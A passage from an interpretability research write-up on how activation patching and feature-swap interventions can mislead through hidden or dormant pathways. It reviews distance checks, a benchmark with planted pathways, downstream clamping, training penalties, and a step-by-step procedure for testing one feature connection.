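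The network distinguishes the inputs by h₃ and h₄, and h₁ and h₂ cancel on both inputs. The swap still gives exactly the value of y found on input B, so h₂ falsely appears to carry the difference between the inputs. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks. Partial cancellation is more plausible, because Rushing and Nanda found neurons that subtract part of an attention head's output.

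The swap supports the claim that y falls by 1 for each unit of h₂ while everything else stays fixed, but it is misleading if used to support the false claim that the network uses h₂ to tell A from B. Even divergence that leaves the output unchanged can undermine a claim about an intermediate layer.

An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the three-unit network with a context signal and a third class, C. The altered state still gives class A when the signal is below 0.75, but it gives class C when the signal is between 0.75 and 1, where no natural state does. They call this a dormant behavioural change, and testing the edit in a single context could miss it.

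### The subspace-patching illusion

*Is this the subspace you are looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how patching along a direction that appears to carry the relevant information can change the output through a pathway that is dormant on normal inputs.

The illusion can occur with only two numbers, n and q. Suppose n is −1 on one input and +1 on another but has no effect on later layers, while q affects the output but is 0 on every input. Neither number alone explains how the network distinguishes the inputs. If we patch along the diagonal direction, in which n and q increase equally, the receiving state (n, q) is (−1, 0) and the donor state is (1, 0). Matching the donor's position along the diagonal means adding (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The difference in n between the two states determined the size of the patch, but the output changes because q is now 1.

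In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed how often patches succeed for the wrong reason in practice. The dispute was hard to settle because, in an ordinary trained network, there is no ground truth for which patches do so.

The risk is probably lower for SAE features than for directions found by DAS. DAS searches for a direction that produces the desired output, so it can find the diagonal above if that direction works. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, and its objective doesn't reward changing the output through q. But an experimenter who tests thousands of features and reports those with the largest effects is also selecting for changes in the output, and some of those features could rank highly because of hidden pathways.

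### Distance from natural activations

Most checks measure how unusual the edited activations are. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in its own answers. They compared activation vectors before and after each edit using cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors' directions match, and the ratio of the vectors' lengths. They judged each change against the variation between pairs of vectors from 3,000 natural runs.

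At the newline after the answer, the middle 90% of natural pairs had cosines from 0.998 to 1.000 and length ratios from 0.90 to 1.10. When Kumaran and colleagues added a confidence direction at their stronger main setting, the cosine fell below this range, to 0.992 for high confidence and 0.994 for low confidence, although they conclude that their interventions stayed within natural variability. A cosine of 0.992 corresponds to a turn of 7.3 degrees, compared with 3.6 degrees at the edge of the natural range. The length ratios stayed within their range.

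Passing this test is also weak evidence that an intervention stayed within the normal range. Natural vectors at this position all point in nearly the same direction, so most of each vector is common to every input. The differences that carry information about confidence are comparatively small and barely affect cosine similarity. Mean ablation, which scored 0.999, is almost certain to pass because the average of many similar vectors is close to all of them. When a swap inserts an entire vector from another run, that vector is natural by definition, and any mismatch is with the other token positions, which the test does not cover.

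The control used by Kumaran and colleagues is more persuasive. Edits at the token after the newline moved the activations about as much as edits at the newline, but did not change the model's stated confidence. The effect at the newline therefore needs a more specific explanation than general disruption.

Mahalanobis distance improves on cosine similarity by measuring each displacement relative to the natural spread in that direction. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A state with both features one unit above their means is at a distance of about 1.0 from the mean state. If one feature is a unit above and the other a unit below, the distance is about 4.5, even though each is still only one standard deviation from its mean.

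*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) includes this check in a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library estimates the natural spread of activations from unedited examples and flags a patched activation if its distance from them exceeds a cut-off. It then labels the divergence harmless if the patch had little effect on the reward, and pernicious if the effect was large. These labels are hard to justify, because a feature with a strong natural influence will also have a large effect, so the method would cast suspicion on the most important connections. Nadaf's experiments don't test whether the labels are right.

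### A benchmark with planted pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether these checks work by building hidden pathways into pretrained models and trying to detect their influence. The benchmark covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks are subject-verb agreement, as in the sentences about keys, and choosing "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that". The interventions replaced whole activation vectors or moved them along average or learned directions, and did not edit SAE features.

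Each planted unit reads one direction in an MLP block's input and switches on above a threshold. Liu and Chen set that threshold slightly higher than the largest value on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is silent on all of them and the model's decisions do not change. An intervention that overshoots the threshold can switch it on. They planted 24 such units at a time, in one of four arrangements:

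- *silent*: the units are new and write directly towards an output token;
- *hijack*: they drive one existing neuron that has a strong effect on the answer;
- *distributed*: they spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons;
- *in-range*: they drive 128 neurons, but each neuron stays within its natural range, so only the combination is abnormal.

Liu and Chen can switch the pathways off, so they know which successes depend on those pathways. They label a success "wrong-mechanism" if the model gives the intended answer with the pathways on but not with them off.

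Each check's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect check scores 1. The table gives the range of average scores across models, tasks and arrangements.

| Check | Single units leave their range | Only the combination is abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
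| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping to natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Local-PCA distance measures how far the edited state lies from a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states. Grant and colleagues' algorithm takes the part of the edit that lies off such a surface, adds it to natural states, and checks whether the output changes. Liu and Chen's two clamping methods test the downstream computation.

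Nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances never scored above 0.62, and on the pronoun task they scored below 0.5 for every model and arrangement. The wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that when a hidden pathway pushes towards the intended answer, a small edit is enough to change the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger edit. If so, a stricter distance cut-off would make the problem worse by discarding genuine successes first.

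Liu and Chen also tested whether the distances could identify which interventions, successful or not, drew more than half of their decision margin from a planted pathway. Nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84. It can detect many of the more extreme edits, but it fails on the ones a researcher would report as successes.

### Clamping the downstream units

The method in the table's fifth row, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), asks how much of a decision disappears when the downstream units have to stay within their natural ranges. It has four steps:

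1. Run the model on natural prompts and group the runs by output, such as "is" or "are". For each group, record the range of every downstream MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the intervention and note the model's answer and its margin, the difference in logits between that answer and the alternative.
3. Repeat the intervention, but move any neuron that is outside the range for that answer to the nearest value inside it. Work from the earlier layers to the later ones, so that each layer receives already corrected inputs.
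4. Subtract the new margin from the old one, count a negative result as zero, and divide by the median margin on natural prompts.

An HPC of 1 means that clamping removed as much margin as a typical natural decision has. Harmless divergence that never reaches the downstream neurons scores zero. The method requires natural prompts but no labels identifying bad interventions.

In the toy network, let the answer be "high" when d is above 2, so that the margin is 1 on both natural inputs. Zeroing a makes d equal 5, which gives "high" with a margin of 3. In natural "high" runs, the normally active unit is always at 3 and the other is inactive. Clamping both units to those values makes d equal 3 and lowers the margin from 3 to 1, so HPC is 2, which correctly indicates the hidden pathway.

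But the answer is still "high", because clamping also raised the normally active unit from 0 to 3. Forcing units into the range for a particular answer can add support for that answer, which makes HPC too low. Silencing only the hidden unit gives d = 0, a margin of −2 and an HPC of 5. Liu and Chen tested a strict version that clamps only neurons active in fewer than 1% of natural runs with the same output. It worked on their new silent units, but scored only 0.51 to 0.77 when the pathways drove neurons that are also active in natural runs.

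The version that clamps every neuron scored 0.82 to 1.00 wherever single units left their range. Liu and Chen describe those arrangements as sanity checks because they built them so that this kind of test could detect them. These scores are averages over configurations, and when Liu and Chen pooled the interventions for GPT-2 on the pronoun task, the same method scored 0.68 to 0.77. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

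The in-range arrangement is the harder test, because clamping changes nothing when every neuron is already within its own range. In GPT-2, HPC scored 0.94 on subject-verb agreement but 0.54 on pronouns. In the three larger models, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70. To detect unusual combinations of in-range values, Liu and Chen first moved each layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural states with the same output, then clamped them. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the two Pythia models, and to 0.85 for Qwen on subject-verb agreement. The scores on pronouns were still 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen. No current check in the benchmark reliably detects this kind of pathway.

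### How often unmodified models show the problem

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to the original models, without planted pathways, and counted successful interventions with an HPC above 1. For whole-vector patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, the average rate of such interventions was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen2.5-7B. Whole-vector patches had a rate of zero in every model and task.

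They also tried to provoke the illusion with a restricted form of DAS, which searched for a direction that changed the answer without using the direction found by ordinary DAS or the directions along which the activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the single most variable direction excluded, none of the search's 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The search probably found parts of the genuine signal outside the excluded directions, which fits the more sceptical side of the earlier dispute.

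Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On subject-verb agreement, 49 of 154 restricted successes (32%) had an HPC above 1 when the search excluded one main direction, and 47 of 155 (30%) did when it excluded four. On pronouns, the rates were 14% and 12%. All the flagged cases came from edits at the final token that pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates because they have no ground truth for an unmodified model and because later layers may compensate for the clamping. The search succeeded on only about 6% of subject-verb examples.

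The low rates elsewhere also call for caution. In the planted models, an HPC above 1 caught 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes in which single units left their range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination was abnormal. A rate near zero is therefore good evidence against the first kind of pathway but almost none against the second. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss pathways that run through attention or other token positions. In Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, it covers only every second downstream layer.

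These results are encouraging but indirect evidence for counterfactual perturbation of features. A whole-vector patch inserts values that occurred together, while a single-feature swap can separate them. Liu and Chen tested neither single-feature swaps nor zero ablation, so the rates don't establish which of the two is safer.

### Keeping interventions in range

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to DAS training. For each swap, they average the natural activations from inputs that already have the combination of values the swap should produce. The penalty grows as the edited activations move away from that average. In a language model based on Llama, small penalties reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a small artificial network, a version of the penalty applied only to the causally relevant dimensions cut the earth mover's distance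 from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy stayed above 99%, and the learned directions transferred better to a different set of classes.

The penalty discourages both harmless and pernicious divergence. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the total distance does not rule out hidden pathways. In the benchmark, the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often the ones closest to natural states, which is a stronger reason for caution.

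Liu and Chen's alternative penalises unnatural activity in the later layers rather than at the edited layer. When they trained DAS on GPT-2 with planted pathways that single units could reveal, 98.5–100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. With the penalty, that share fell to 4.5–4.7%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. This large improvement requires a natural mechanism for the search to find. When they excluded the genuine directions, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but 92–100% of the remaining ones still relied on the planted pathways. They tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

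A third approach moves the edited activations back towards natural ones. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on a language model's activations and used it to project steered activations back onto the learned distribution. Liu and Chen point out that this method also works at the edited layer and does not examine the effects on later layers.

Projection can also remove a natural effect. In Grant and colleagues' three-unit network, the mean-difference patch moves one class-B state into class A through the hidden unit and another through a unit that is active on natural class-A inputs. Projecting either edited state onto the region spanned by class A gives the average of the two natural class-A states, which is not itself a natural state. The network's score there is zero, so both effects disappear, including the one through the naturally active unit.

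The two penalties are of little use for measuring a given SAE feature, because the feature's direction is already fixed and there is nothing to train. Projection is possible, but it may partly undo the intended change, and it also changes other features, so the score no longer describes one feature. In most cases, the practical options are to choose a closer donor, make a smaller edit, or swap a group of features that normally change together and report their joint effect.

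### A procedure for one connection

This procedure adapts the tests above to a single pair of features. Liu and Chen validated clamping only for choices between two answers, so applying it to a downstream feature's value needs its own controls.

1. State the claim. If the question is what happens when someone deletes the feature, measure the deletion and keep any hidden pathway in the result. The remaining steps are for claims about normal computation.

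2. Look for natural examples of the edited state. The inserted value should lie within the feature's natural range, and some natural inputs should combine it with roughly the current values of the features most correlated with it. If none do, try another donor before going further.

3. Report the Mahalanobis distance of the edited state alongside the distances of held-out natural states. A large distance is a reason to inspect the edit, but a small one is not a reason to trust it.

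4. Record the downstream units on the way to the target feature and list those outside their natural ranges. Take the ranges from natural runs in which the target feature has a value similar to the one it has after the edit. Include attention outputs and other token positions if the effect could travel through them.

5. Repeat the edit with those units clamped, and recompute the influence score. Also clamp an unedited run in the same way, to see how much the clamping changes by itself. If the score falls substantially, try clamping only the units that are normally silent, and check whether later layers are compensating.

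6. Project the downstream activations onto nearby natural states and measure the score once more. A large change is a reason to suspect an abnormal combination. No change is weak evidence, given the failures on in-range pathways.

7. Plant a pathway of known strength in a copy of the model, including one that keeps every unit in range, and see whether steps 4 to 6 detect it. Without this control, a clean result could mean either that the edit was safe or that the test was blind.

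8. Repeat the edit in several contexts and with intermediate values. If the score changes abruptly, rerun the clamping test on both sides of the change, since a hidden pathway may be active on only one of them.
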